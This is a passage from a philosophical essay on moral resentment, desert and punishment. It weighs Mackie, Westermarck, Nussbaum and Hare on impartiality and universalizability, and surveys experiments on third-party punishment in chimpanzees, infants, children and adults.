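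We could try to do without the positive principle. The magistrate would then punish only the guilty, never beyond proportion, and only when punishment does some good, such as deterring other foremen. Mackie calls this the standard compromise and thinks most people would find it unsatisfactory on reflection, because they don't like hurting a man for other people's benefit unless they can add that he deserves it. Mackie even thinks that desert is part of what we mean by "wrong", so that calling an act wrong means saying that it deserves a hostile response, as well as that it is harmful or forbidden.

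Mackie tries to resolve the problem by asking why people *see* wrong actions as calling for penalties. Like Westermarck, he thinks natural selection favored resentment because it discourages further injuries. Resentment then became more general. It stopped referring to a particular victim, and people who only knew about the injury came to share it. Mackie thinks this happened because people each gained from resenting injuries on one another's behalf. If Ana's workmates get angry about her wages, she will probably get angry about theirs.

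Nobody needs to calculate this, and the workmates' anger is sincere. Mackie doesn't claim that the habit spread because it was good for the group, since a practice that would help everyone may never catch on unless it benefits the individuals who adopt it. He thinks people came to share resentment only of certain harms. They resent theft together, for example, but not commercial competition, though a shopkeeper may lose more to a rival than to a burglar. This account of how people came to feel as they do is a hypothesis. Experiments on third-party punishment, in which people pay to penalise someone who wronged a stranger, provide evidence about part of it.

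### Does the explanation undermine desert?

A belief can have an evolutionary history and still be true. People may have evolved to fear snakes, for example, partly because some snakes are dangerous. By contrast, Mackie explains the belief in desert through injuries, retaliation and cooperation, without assuming that anybody really deserves to suffer. If he is right, people would believe in desert whether or not the belief was true, so their conviction that the foreman deserves to suffer is poor evidence that he does.

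IAI's *Morality is motivated by getting revenge* similarly argues that people believe in desert because they need it to justify their wish to strike back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* reports a suspicion, going back to Nietzsche, that retributive intuitions come from a mixture of fear, envy, cruelty and other feelings few people would admit to.

By itself, this kind of argument proves too much. People probably also benefited from resenting attacks on the innocent, but hardly anyone would conclude that punishing the innocent might be all right. Desert is more vulnerable because the attempts to justify it seem to fail. Mackie can defend the ban on punishing the innocent by appealing to their rights, but he finds nothing comparable to support the claim that the guilty ought to suffer. His explanation therefore doesn't refute that claim, but it does mean that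 its defenders can't rely on how widely and strongly people feel it and need some other support.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says defenders of retribution would have to connect it with other deeply held moral principles. Bennett's *Retributivism* discusses recent theories that try to justify punishment as denunciation or as an expression of moral emotions. A defender of such a theory could deny that denunciation is valuable only for its effects. We owe an apology to someone we have hurt even if it will do no good, and perhaps we owe the victim a condemnation of the crime in the same way. But the magistrate can condemn the foreman in a sentence or two, so the defender still has to explain why she should also fine him.

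### Can punishment do without resentment?

For centuries, many reformers have hoped to keep punishment but drop retribution. Hobbes wrote that the aim of punishment was "not a revenge, but terrour", and others have wanted it to reform the criminal. Westermarck calls people who think punishment can be made independent of moral resentment "victims of an illusion".

He shows this by following each theory to its consequences. If we punish only to deter, we have no reason to limit punishment to the offender. Threatening the foreman's children might work better than threatening the foreman, and if usefulness alone makes a punishment just, doing so would not be unjust. We would also have to threaten people most severely where they are most tempted, so a foreman who kept the pay out of desperation might get a heavier sentence than one who kept it out of idle spite.

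If we punish only to reform, habitual drunkards and vagrants might stay in prison for life, because they are the hardest to change, while someone who committed a single serious crime might soon go free. We would have no reason to punish a man we knew to be beyond reform. Westermarck also asks why anyone would choose pain to improve people's characters.

Westermarck thinks the deterrence and reform theories of punishment both grew out of the resentment they reject. Resentment tends to remove a cause of pain, which is close to the aim of deterrence. Thoughtful resentment also lasts until the offender's will is no longer offensive, so it subsides when he repents. The reform theory keeps this demand for repentance. Westermarck thinks the doctrine of forgiveness is also consistent with his view, because it forbids personal hatred and revenge, but most of its teachers still allowed impartial indignation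 and punishment.

The English philosopher Carveth Read complained that these arguments test each aim as if it were the only one. Westermarck replied that he was discussing one principle at a time. That is fair, but arguments against each aim alone don't refute a combination of them. A magistrate who accepts the standard compromise has no reason to punish the foreman's children, because her rule forbids punishing the innocent. Westermarck could say that the rule also began as a feeling, sympathy for people who suffer undeservedly. He may be right, but people can keep to a rule for reasons unrelated to its origin.

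To find out whether the magistrate wants prevention or retribution, suppose the town could prevent wages from ever being withheld by having the bank pay workers directly, so that fining this foreman would not affect anyone's future conduct. If she is content to make him pay what he owes and close the case, she was only interested in prevention. If she feels that he is getting away with it, she wants retribution, whatever theory she holds. Westermarck would expect the second reaction. He may be right about most magistrates, but nothing in his argument shows that the first is impossible.

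### Nussbaum on payback

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks we should try to be like the first magistrate. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she argues that ordinary anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, which can take one of two roads. One is the "road of payback", a phrase quoted in Prospect's *Anger and Forgiveness*, where people imagine that the wrongdoer's suffering somehow helps restore what he damaged. Thomason's review of the book, also titled *Anger and Forgiveness*, quotes her reply that "some type of magical thinking" is going on. Nussbaum told the University of Chicago Magazine that even proportionate payback doesn't balance out the offence, because it doesn't bring back the dead.

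Paying Ana her wages does restore what she lost, but letting down the tyres restores nothing, and neither does a fine that goes to the treasury. The stranger on the bus has nothing to gain, but if she wants the foreman to suffer so that things will be even again, she is making the same mistake as Ana, as would a magistrate who wanted this.

On the "road of status", Ana wants to bring the foreman down because he made her feel small. This can work, since flat tyres might make him look ridiculous. Nussbaum objects that this is narcissistic and treats every injury as a problem about who ranks above whom. Being an outsider does help here, because the stranger's own rank isn't at stake.

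Nussbaum fully accepts only one kind of anger, which she calls Transition-Anger. Its entire content is that something outrageous has happened and someone must do something about it. According to Philosophy Now's *Anger and Forgiveness by Martha Nussbaum*, she allows punishment as a deterrent but not as payback.

Westermarck would doubt that Transition-Anger is moral disapproval, because it lacks the desire to make the offender suffer. When people told him that wrongdoing made them feel only sorrow or compassion, he suspected that they "do not understand their own minds". But his claim is about what people feel, while Nussbaum's is about whether the feeling makes sense, and the wish for payback wouldn't be reasonable just because nobody could get rid of it.

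Nussbaum may be too quick to call every such wish confused. Westermarck quotes Francis Bacon's remark that the delight of revenge lies less in doing the hurt than in making the other person repent. Ana might want a fine because talking to the foreman has got her nowhere and she hopes a fine will make him see what he did. That hope involves no magical thinking, though Nussbaum could ask whether a fine is a good way to achieve it. Strict retributivists claim only that the foreman deserves to suffer, not that his suffering restores anything. The charge of magical thinking therefore doesn't apply to them, but they still have to answer Mackie's question about why a wrong should call for pain.

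### Three impartial towns

The stranger's wish to see the foreman punished can pass the substitution test, and she would drop or moderate it whenever Smith's spectator would. Impartiality does much to restrain anger here.

But imagine three towns that deal with such foremen differently. In the first, the magistrate makes them pay only what they owe. In the second, she also fines them, and in the third, she has them flogged in the market square. Each magistrate treats every foreman alike, has no stake in any of the cases, and sincerely believes she would deserve the same treatment if she did the same thing. Each town's response is its usual one for this offence, and each town scales its penalties for other offences in proportion.

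The magistrates are equally impartial, but they can't all be right about what the foreman deserves. To choose between them, we would need to know why he should suffer at all for keeping a worker's wages, or what good his suffering would do. A magistrate can be impartial without being able to answer either question.

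## Must a moral judgment apply to everyone alike?

People who say that moral judgments must be general may mean only that a judge must treat like cases alike. A magistrate who has all foremen flogged meets that demand, as does one who only makes them pay what they owe. People could also mean that a judge must be willing to accept her own verdict if she were in the other person's position, or that she must give everybody's wishes equal weight. Mackie separated these demands in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) and called them three stages of universalization, which means extending a judgment from one case to all others like it.

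### The foreman's principle

Suppose the stranger asks the foreman to justify himself, and he answers, "A foreman may keep the pay of any worker who won't stand up to him."

Mackie begins with a demand we can call "no names". The mere fact that I am one person and you are another can't make an act right for me and wrong for you. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender (1980), in *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me?*, repeats Mackie's example of an attitude this excludes, that of an ascetic who forbids himself some indulgence but doesn't condemn it in others. The foreman would also break the demand if he thought it acceptable for him to keep Ana's pay but not for anyone to keep his. But his principle mentions neither of them, and he is happy for other foremen to follow it, so he meets the demand.

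The next demand is that the foreman imagine he is the worker, with rent due and no other job to go to, and ask whether he would still accept the principle. Mackie wants him to do this even if the reversal could never happen. Most foremen would then give up the principle. But the foreman still has his own values when he imagines this. If he admires self-reliance above everything else, he may say that a worker who lets people rob him deserves it, and that he would deserve it too.

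To meet the demand for equal weight, the foreman must also imagine having Ana's tastes and ideals. Ana would much rather have steady pay than a chance to prove her toughness, so he can no longer defend his principle by citing what he would put up with. *J.L. Mackie's Shmoral Realism* (2016) quotes Mackie as looking for "an acceptable compromise between the different actual points of view", so the foreman's love of self-reliance still counts for something. A compromise would almost certainly give Ana her wages, since a week's pay matters more to her than a lesson in toughness matters to him, but it might leave workers to check their own payslips.

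Mackie thought that the claim to objectivity in moral judgments gives some support to changing places. If Ana's timidity really makes it all right to keep her pay, it should look that way from her position as well as from the foreman's. But the claim doesn't support equal weight, because someone who thinks his ideals are objectively valid will easily conclude that he can ignore everybody else's. *J.L. Mackie's Shmoral Realism* therefore treats equal weight as Mackie's proposal for a reformed morality, which people could adopt once they stopped believing in objective values. Meilaender thinks only the no-names demand could plausibly be part of the logic of moral language, and notes that Mackie had doubts even about that.

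### Selfish principles without names

The demand that a moral judgment mention nobody by name excludes less than it seems to. The foreman could say that any foreman with a green van, a glass eye and a brother in the firm may keep a worker's pay. This rule names nobody but applies only to him. To detect that he is favouring himself, we have to ask what he would say about an imaginary case in which he is the worker and someone else is the foreman with those features. This test already goes some way towards asking him to change places with the worker.

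He could also be selfish without any trick, by saying that everyone should do whatever is best for himself. In *Sidgwick's Pessimism*, Mackie (1976) asks whether anyone can prove such an egoist wrong. Mackie thinks a proof would work only if the egoist claimed that his own happiness was objectively good, because he would then have to say the same of other people's. But the egoist can instead say that keeping the money is right *for him* and that getting it back is right *for Ana*. He would then be applying the same standard to both of them while keeping the money.

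"Everyone should favour their own kin" is also fully general, although it tells people to be partial. A person can accept it and still judge other families' conduct impartially, as we saw with friends and spouses. But suppose the rule is that everyone should *judge* in favour of their own kin. The brother then says that the foreman did nothing wrong, and Ana's cousin says that he did. Each follows the same general rule and would expect the other to do so, but their verdicts depend entirely on who is related to whom.

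### Hare and the fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare called a principle "universal" if it refers to no individuals, and "general" if it covers a wide range of acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains, "Always give true evidence on oath" is as universal as "Always tell the truth", but much more specific. So a universal principle about wages can include an exception for court orders, and as many other exceptions as we like.

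Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, argues that the meaning of moral words commits anyone who makes a moral judgment to a universal principle, just as someone who calls one thing red has to call anything of exactly the same colour red. He insists that this is a thesis of logic and that nothing substantially moral follows from it alone. To reach moral conclusions, he adds the claim that to say sincerely that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it, somewhat as a command does.

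Hare illustrates the argument with three people. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says only "I will put A into prison", we may have no argument against him. If he says that he *ought* to do it, he accepts a principle under which C ought to put B in prison. B won't want to prescribe that, so he has to withdraw the "ought". Hare thinks the argument works even if B has no debts, because B would still have to prescribe his own imprisonment for the imaginary case in which he is in A's position.

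The foreman is in B's position if the firm's client is late paying him. The argument works on him because he himself wants his money and is willing to imagine being Ana. Nothing in the logic of "ought" makes it bad to go unpaid. The argument won't work if he avoids moral words and just says he is keeping the pay.

It also won't work on someone Hare calls a fanatic, who cares so much about an ideal that he accepts the consequences for himself. The encyclopedia article *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* explains this with Captain Bligh of the *Bounty*, who wants a sailor called Burkitt flogged. If Bligh thinks he ought to do it, he has to prescribe that someone flog him if he is ever in Burkitt's position. Hardly anyone could agree to that, but Bligh could if he would rather be flogged than see disobedience go unpunished. Similarly, the foreman who admires self-reliance may sincerely prescribe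 that he should go unpaid if he is ever too frightened to complain. Smith's spectator had the same trouble with a man who would accept low pay himself if he were a labourer.

Hare later tried to answer the fanatic by treating ideals as one kind of preference. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that when I suppose that I am Ana, I already give her preferences weight as if they were mine. Since a universal principle covers every position I might be in, I have to weigh everyone's preferences by their strength. The foreman is a kind of egoist if he puts his ideal ahead of other people's stronger preferences. He would be justified only if his wish to see timid workers go unpaid outweighed the wishes of everyone it hurt, which Hare thought possible but very unlikely.

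In effect, Hare claimed to derive equal weight for everyone's preferences from the meaning of "ought" and "I", and arrived at a form of utilitarianism on which we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. Few philosophers accepted the derivation. I can imagine being Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo, without giving his wish any weight in deciding who should have won. Hare also needs to decide which preferences count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the pharaoh Cheops, who may have wanted a big funeral, and people who have strong wishes about what their neighbours eat. The meaning of "I" seems unlikely to settle whether these preferences matter.

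In *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), a reply to Mackie, Hare found it mysterious that people who believe in a right to equal concern and respect object when utilitarians give equal weight to equal interests. But someone can respect Ana by refusing to let the foreman's wishes, however strong, count against her claim to her wages. That person may be wrong about how to respect people, but they disagree with Hare about morality and are not misusing the word "ought".

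### Who belongs to "everyone"?

A moral principle that mentions no particular person can still exclude most of humanity. Westermarck reports that in ancient Athens, a man who intentionally killed a citizen faced death and the loss of his property, while one who killed a non-citizen faced only exile. Medieval congregations along the Baltic coast prayed for God to bless their shores with many shipwrecks, because they took the survivors' goods.

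Westermarck denied that impartiality forces people to give up rules that favor their own group. If they think it wrong to cheat a member of their own group but all right to cheat a foreigner, impartiality only requires them to apply this rule whatever the nationality of the person judging, so they must accept that foreigners may cheat them in return. Westermarck finds nothing unreasonable in putting his own family or country first, provided that he allows everyone else to do the same. But if he thought that foreigners had a duty to him and he had none to them, he would have to point to some relevant difference in the circumstances.

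Westermarck credited wider sympathy instead, and thought that trade and travel had helped by making strangers more familiar. The Roman Stoic Seneca argued that since it is a crime to injure one's country, it is also a crime to injure any human being, who is a fellow citizen of a larger state. But Westermarck suspected that such arguments convinced the Stoics partly because they lived in huge empires that had already mixed nations together. He also observed that nearly all the duties people recognise towards all mankind are duties *not* to do things, such as killing and stealing. A little concern for distant people might be enough for those duties.

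McDougall objected that modern communications had brought nations into closer contact than ever, yet national prejudice had only grown. Westermarck answered that even modern nationalism was mild compared with how people once treated foreigners. His reply, written in 1932, looks less convincing now. His history also doesn't separate the causes very well, because trade gave people self-interested reasons to treat foreigners decently, as he admits, and also brought them new arguments as well as new friendships.

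Westermarck's logical point is stronger than his historical one. We can't infer "foreigners count" from "treat like cases alike" without deciding that being a foreigner makes no relevant difference. Reasoning can help with that decision by showing that the supposed differences don't exist or that people ignore them when it suits them. Westermarck himself says that people may need to reflect to find out whether their impartiality is real.

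### Captain Vere's decision

Some philosophers deny that a moral judgment must apply even to similar cases. Peter Winch argued for this view in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965), using Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Claggart, a petty officer on a warship, falsely accuses the young sailor Billy Budd of inciting a mutiny. Billy, too shocked to speak, strikes and kills him. Captain Vere thinks Billy is morally innocent, but naval law requires the death penalty for killing a superior. Vere decides he must uphold the law, and Billy is hanged.

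Winch imagined himself in Vere's position and concluded that he could not have condemned Billy. According to Vaughan (2025), in *Moral Particulars in Literature*, Winch was not relying on any consideration that Vere had overlooked. Yet Winch thought that Vere had acted rightly. In his view, a person who asks "What ought I to do?" in such a situation is partly finding out what is morally possible for him, and another person may find out something different. His argument concerns only these first-person judgments. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) defends the argument and claims that nobody has refuted it.

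Something similar could happen at the labour office. The office has to reject claims that arrive after a deadline, and Ana's is a day late. Two officers agree that the deadline protects people from favouritism and that turning Ana away would be unjust. One rejects the claim. The other finds that she can't, and each thinks the other did the right thing.

Vaughan sets out the obvious objection that Winch contradicts himself. If Billy ought to hang, it can't also be true that he ought not to. Vere thinks anyone in his position should follow the naval code, so he doesn't seem to think he is making a personal discovery. If Vere is right, Winch would have acted wrongly by refusing to follow the code. Alweiss, in *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), also denies that Winch's examples prove his point.

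Thomas (1997), in *Values Reasons and Perspectives*, finds it unclear whether Winch and Vere judge on the same basis. If they don't, the example is less puzzling, because they may disagree about what matters. So Thomas adapts the example to cover people who broadly agree about what matters.

It seems better to say that both officers made a permissible choice than to count the agent's character among the relevant facts. "An officer in this position may accept the claim or reject it" is itself a general judgment, and it explains why each can respect the other's decision. Counting character would also keep the judgment general, since anyone with Vere's character should do what Vere did, and Winch has a different character. But if we can always add the agent's character, the foreman can say that keeping people's wages is right for a man like him. Winch could object that each officer felt that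 she *had* to decide as she did. That may be true, but she can feel that she had no choice without judging what other officers should do.

Meilaender also uses the example of Captain Oates, who was slowing down Robert Scott's party on the way back from the South Pole and walked out of the tent to die. The philosopher W. D. Hudson, defending Hare, supposed that Oates would have blamed anyone in the same position who stayed inside. Meilaender finds this implausible. If everyone had to do what Oates did, he says, we would learn little from the act about what kind of man Oates was. But if Oates had killed his companions to make his own food last longer, we would condemn him, and anyone else who did it, without asking about their ideals. Alasdair MacIntyre draws a similar conclusion from Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a pupil who had to choose between staying with his mother and going to war. When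 someone in that position says "I ought to go", he may be announcing his decision without implying that other sons ought to do the same.

These examples are convincing about some uses of "ought". Ana's friend might say "I ought to take her some groceries" and think no worse of the workmates who stay at home. But they don't weaken the stranger's claim that the foreman did wrong. Meilaender accepts that basic duties apply to everyone, and he would include some duties to help. Anyone who sees a neighbour's child playing in a busy street has to move her. But if I can't swim, I don't have to go in after a drowning child, though I may feel that I ought to try.

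### Dancy's objection to principles

Jonathan Dancy, another British philosopher, has a broader objection. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on moral principles. He argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to give it back. But if I find out you stole it from a library, I may have no reason to return it to you.

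The same can happen with wages. Ana finished her work, which is a reason to pay her. But if the foreman had hired a man to burn down a competitor's shed, finishing the job would hardly be a reason to pay him.

A defender of principles can reply that we only need a more specific one, about *honest* work. Dancy thinks that exceptions will keep turning up, and that a principle that included every relevant detail would be too long to use and might fit only one case. This is a good argument against relying on short rules. It is weaker against Hare, who allowed his principles to be as specific as necessary. Dancy also accepts that two cases alike in every other respect couldn't differ morally, but he would call this useless, since no two real cases are exactly alike.

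The requirement that a moral judgment apply to everyone alike still has some use, because people have to decide which details to ignore. Vaughan, who is sympathetic to particularism, mentions Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who notices so much about every situation that he can't function. A judge who treated every detail as potentially decisive would have the same problem. When the stranger says that the foreman did wrong because he kept the pay for a week's honest work, she doesn't need a complete list of exceptions. But if she excuses another foreman who does the same, it is fair to ask her what was different.

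### What the brother has to explain

Suppose someone asks the brother this about the client who withheld a payment from him. He might say that the client was rich and the firm is struggling, or that Ana was often late. These may be bad excuses, but by offering one he admits that he needs a difference between the cases. Or he might say that the foreman is his brother. In that case he has stopped claiming the foreman did nothing wrong and is only saying whose side he is on.

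The no-names demand is therefore plausible as a condition on any verdict that someone did wrong or deserves blame. Anyone who gives such a verdict commits herself to judging similar cases the same way or pointing out a relevant difference. Her verdict can still be a moral judgment if she sometimes fails to keep that commitment. Otherwise hardly anyone would ever have made a moral judgment, and we couldn't accuse the brother of making an inconsistent one.

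Imagining oneself in another person's place is a moral ideal. The passenger who laughs at Ana's anger may never have imagined being a labourer, but he can still sincerely think that she has no right to complain, and he would say the same about any other labourer. His verdict is a moral judgment, though probably a worse one than he would make if he had imagined being in her place.

Giving everyone's preferences equal weight is also an ideal, and a more controversial one. Some abolitionists gave no weight to how much slaveholders valued their way of life. If moral judgment required equal weight, the abolitionists' condemnation of slavery wouldn't have been a moral judgment. It clearly was, and many people would say they were right to leave those preferences out.

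## Do people and other animals feel anger on behalf of strangers?

The stranger on the bus gets angry about wages owed to someone else. Smith's and Westermarck's accounts both depend on people like her, because they trace ideas such as desert and wrongness to anger that a person can feel without a stake in the case. If people only got angry about injuries to themselves and their friends, there would be very little moral disapproval in Westermarck's sense. More recently, biologists, psychologists and economists have tested whether disinterested anger exists. They usually study third-party punishment, in which a witness gets the chance to punish someone who has wronged another individual (the second party).

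These experiments measure what the witness does, and she can pull a rope or spend money for many reasons besides anger at the wrong. She may envy the wrongdoer or want others to think well of her. She may also be furious and still do nothing.

### Chimpanzees and stolen food

Chimpanzees do retaliate on their own behalf. *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, by Jensen, Call and Tomasello, reports that captive chimpanzees knocked food away from a companion who had stolen it from them, but not when they had missed out on food for some other reason. According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, there is also evidence that chimpanzees will go to some trouble to watch a human who treated them badly being punished.

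In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012) tested whether chimpanzees would punish a thief who stole from another chimpanzee. Thirteen chimpanzees took turns as victim, thief and witness. According to National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*, the three animals sat in separate cages around a box of food. The victim moved five sliders until the food dropped to the bottom, where she could reach it. The thief could then pull a rope to drag the food away. The witness could pull another rope to open a trapdoor in front of the thief's cage, so that the stolen food fell out of reach. The witness could never get the food, so he had nothing to gain by pulling.

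Dominant chimpanzees punished subordinates who stole their food. But when a thief took another chimpanzee's food, witnesses opened the trapdoor no more often than when the experimenter had taken it away. Witnesses who ranked high or were related to the victim were no more likely to open it. Keith Jensen told Science Update that if chimpanzees had a rule that stealing is bad, and "not just stealing from me", the theft should have upset the witness.

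The dominant chimpanzees punished thieves who stole from them, but not thieves who stole from others, even when the victim was a relative. The lack of punishment on behalf of relatives is hard to reconcile with Westermarck's view that anger on behalf of others comes from affection.

But a chimpanzee who leaves the rope alone may still be angry. De Waal told National Geographic that an ape rarely gets the chance to remove another's food without getting it for himself, so the situation may have meant little to the witnesses. He added that early experiments had also failed to find chimpanzees helping each other spontaneously, but better ones later found it. Jensen replied that science works by disconfirming hypotheses, and asked why, if other animals do punish on behalf of third parties, we see so little of it. The experiment supports a narrow conclusion about behaviour, that in this setting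 chimpanzees who will punish a thief for robbing them don't punish one for robbing others.

### Breaking up fights

Chimpanzees sometimes step into other chimpanzees' fights. In *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012) studied what they call policing, in which a bystander intervenes in a fight without attacking either side in particular. They watched a group of 11 at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland, for 586 hours. The group was unsettled because the zoo had just brought in three new females and the two top males were swapping ranks. The researchers recorded 438 conflicts, and those two males policed 69 of them. In 31 cases a male walked up and stood close by, and in 26 he ran between the fighters. Sixty of the 69 fights stopped at once, and the males met with aggression only once.

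The researchers compared three explanations. A male who wanted to protect his rank should break up fights between other males, and one who wanted to keep new females from leaving should break up fights between females. If policing serves to keep the group stable, high-ranking animals of both sexes should do it, in fights of every kind, and mostly when the group is unsettled. The Gossau records weren't enough to choose between these explanations, because only males policed there and one of them tended to intervene in fights between males. The researchers therefore added records from three other zoos. At Arnhem, chimpanzees policed 2.7% of conflicts in an unstable period and 0.8% in stable ones. At Chester, they policed 0.2% of 4,000 conflicts while the group was unstable and none of 256 later. High-ranking females sometimes intervened at both zoos. These results best fit the group-stability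 explanation, although policing was rare everywhere and most of the added records came from studies with other purposes.

Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that "community concern", a wish for peace in the group, may move the arbitrators. Policing makes a group more stable, but that doesn't show that the arbitrator wants stability. He might be asserting his dominance, protecting females or trying to make allies, as National Geographic points out. Jensen suggested that he might just find fighting annoying. The researchers reply to Jensen that noisy conflicts were frequent while policing was rare. That is only partly convincing, because arbitrators at Gossau were most likely to step into fights between more than two animals, which were probably also the noisiest.

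Other evidence about concern in apes is mixed. *Does Sympathy Motivate Prosocial Behaviour in Great Apes?* compared four species and found that, overall, apes passed sticks to a companion no more often when it had been harmed than when it hadn't. Only orangutans in a sanctuary passed sticks more often to a harmed companion.

Even if community concern does move the arbitrators, it differs from indignation, which is directed against a wrongdoer, such as a thief. A male can run between two fighting females without having a view about which of them started it, and the researchers distinguish policing from punishment because punishment picks out a wrongdoer. Smith's spectator, by contrast, takes the victim's side once she knows what happened. The males at Gossau were impartial, but their behavior doesn't show that they blamed anyone.

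### Liking those who help others

Westermarck found no sign that the lower animals feel grateful for kindness shown to others, and later experiments on chimpanzees suggest he was right. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* describes an experiment in which one chimpanzee gave up a guaranteed reward and let a second one decide who got food. The second was then more likely to feed the first. But in follow-up studies, chimpanzees didn't give food to individuals they had only seen help someone else, so they seemed to be making friends rather than rewarding good conduct.

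Human infants once seemed very different. In 2007 the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues showed babies a character who tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character helped it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between those two, most babies reached for the helper. If the finding is right, people approve of kindness to strangers before they can talk, and long before anyone can teach them a moral rule.

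The result has not held up well. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers who pool their results, ran a much larger test. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and could use the results of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who watched the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants watched characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of them chose the one who pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

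The hill may be a poor way to test the idea. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a story about a ball instead and measured which character the infants looked at. They looked more at the helper. The researchers think looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, let infants punish a character on a screen by looking at it. When an infant fixed its gaze on a character, a stone fell and crushed that character. Across five experiments with 120 infants, eight-month-olds looked more at the character who had behaved badly towards another.

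It is hard to be sure that an eight-month-old wants the stone to fall, and these samples are small compared with that of the ManyBabies study. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), which looks back on ten years of such projects, concludes that some findings about infants replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples alone won't remove the limits of current methods. So it remains uncertain whether moral approval is present in the first year.

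The evidence is better for older children. Riedl, Jensen and colleagues mention in *Restorative justice in children* that children share more with a puppet that helped someone else than with one that behaved harmfully. These children give something up for a puppet that has done nothing for them, which the chimpanzees did not do for one another. This looks like Westermarck's moral approval, though the children may also expect a helpful puppet to be a good partner.

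### Children and their own group

In *Development of in-group favoritism in children's third-party punishment of selfishness*, Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken (2014) tested whether children will also make a sacrifice to punish selfishness. They put six- and eight-year-olds into new blue and yellow teams that meant nothing outside the laboratory. Each participant then learned that one child had refused to share with a third, and could give up something of their own to punish the selfish child. The researchers varied the teams of the selfish child and the victim.

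Both six- and eight-year-olds were willing to give something up to punish wrongs done to others. But the six-year-olds punished more when the selfish child came from the other team, and more when the victim came from their own. Harvard Gazette's *Fighting unfairness* (2014) reports that by the age of eight, children were more likely to intervene whether or not the victim was on their team. They still punished selfish members of the other team more harshly.

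This experiment comes close to a real version of the substitution test, because the selfish act stays the same and only the witness's tie to the parties changes. The six-year-olds fail the test for both victims and offenders, while the eight-year-olds fail it only for offenders. Old friendships or quarrels can't explain the bias, since the teams had no history. Westermarck would still call much of this anger moral, as long as the child doesn't notice that team colours affect it.

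Group bias can also make people stricter with their own group. Neuroscience News' *Young children willing to punish misbehavior, even at personal cost* describes an experiment in which the youngest children were more than twice as likely to punish a girl called Stacey when she belonged to another group. But children who wore a sheriff's badge punished her more when she belonged to their own group. The researchers think that people care more about their own group's conduct when they feel responsible for it. The children with badges were still no more impartial than the others, because they had only become stricter with their own group.

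Adults also favour their own group when they punish unfairness. *The Development of Intergroup Cooperation* summarises studies in which adults were more likely to punish unfairness by an outsider, and punished more harshly when the unfairness hurt their own group. Schiller, Baumgartner and Knoch (2014), in *Intergroup bias in third-party punishment*, trace the bias to both favouritism towards insiders and discrimination against outsiders. Hume and Smith expected this kind of bias, which is why they thought our first feelings need correcting.

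### A dictator, a recipient and a witness

The best-known experiment on adult witnesses is a game that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004. Three students play it once and never learn who the others are. A, whom economists call the dictator, has 100 points and may give B up to 50 of them, in steps of ten. B starts with nothing and has to accept whatever A decides. C, the witness, has 50 points and may spend some of them on "deduction points", each of which takes one point from C and three from A. The instructions never use the word "punish". Each point is worth 0.3 Swiss francs, so C loses money by punishing A and gets nothing back.

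| A gives B | Points before C acts (A / B / C) | What C spends on average | Points afterwards (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 / 50 | 14 | 58 / 0 / 36 |
| 20 | 80 / 20 / 50 | about 8 | about 55 / 20 / 42 |
| 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | almost nothing | about 50 / 50 / 50 |

Sixty-six students took part, 22 in each role. Whenever A gave less than half, roughly 60% of the witnesses punished. For every ten points A's gift fell short of half, C spent another 2.8 on average, which reduced A's total by 8.4. The middle row of the table follows from this trend. A dictator who kept everything still came out slightly ahead, with 58 points on average, compared with 50 for sharing equally. The recipients had expected about this much punishment.

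Fehr and Fischbacher also ran a cooperation game. A and B each have ten points, which they can keep or give to the other player, in which case the experimenter triples them. If both give, each gets 30. If only one does, he ends up with nothing and the other has 40. Here, too, up to roughly 60% of witnesses punished people who broke the norm of cooperation. In further experiments, victims punished much more heavily than witnesses did.

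A selfish witness would never have spent a point in these games. Since the players are anonymous and meet only once, C can't be hoping that A or B will return the favour. Outside the laboratory, as Fehr and Fischbacher say, we usually can't tell whether people punish for their reputation or for others. The stranger on the bus might speak up partly to impress the other passengers.

Costly punishment may also be rarer in ordinary life than the game suggests. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* accepts the laboratory evidence that people want to punish those who break norms, but discusses it under the heading "Costly punishment is rare and old". Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues say that most small-scale human foragers don't punish this way. The stranger has options that require less sacrifice, such as calling the foreman a disgrace or refusing to work for him, but the game offers C none of them.

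### Envy and imagined anger

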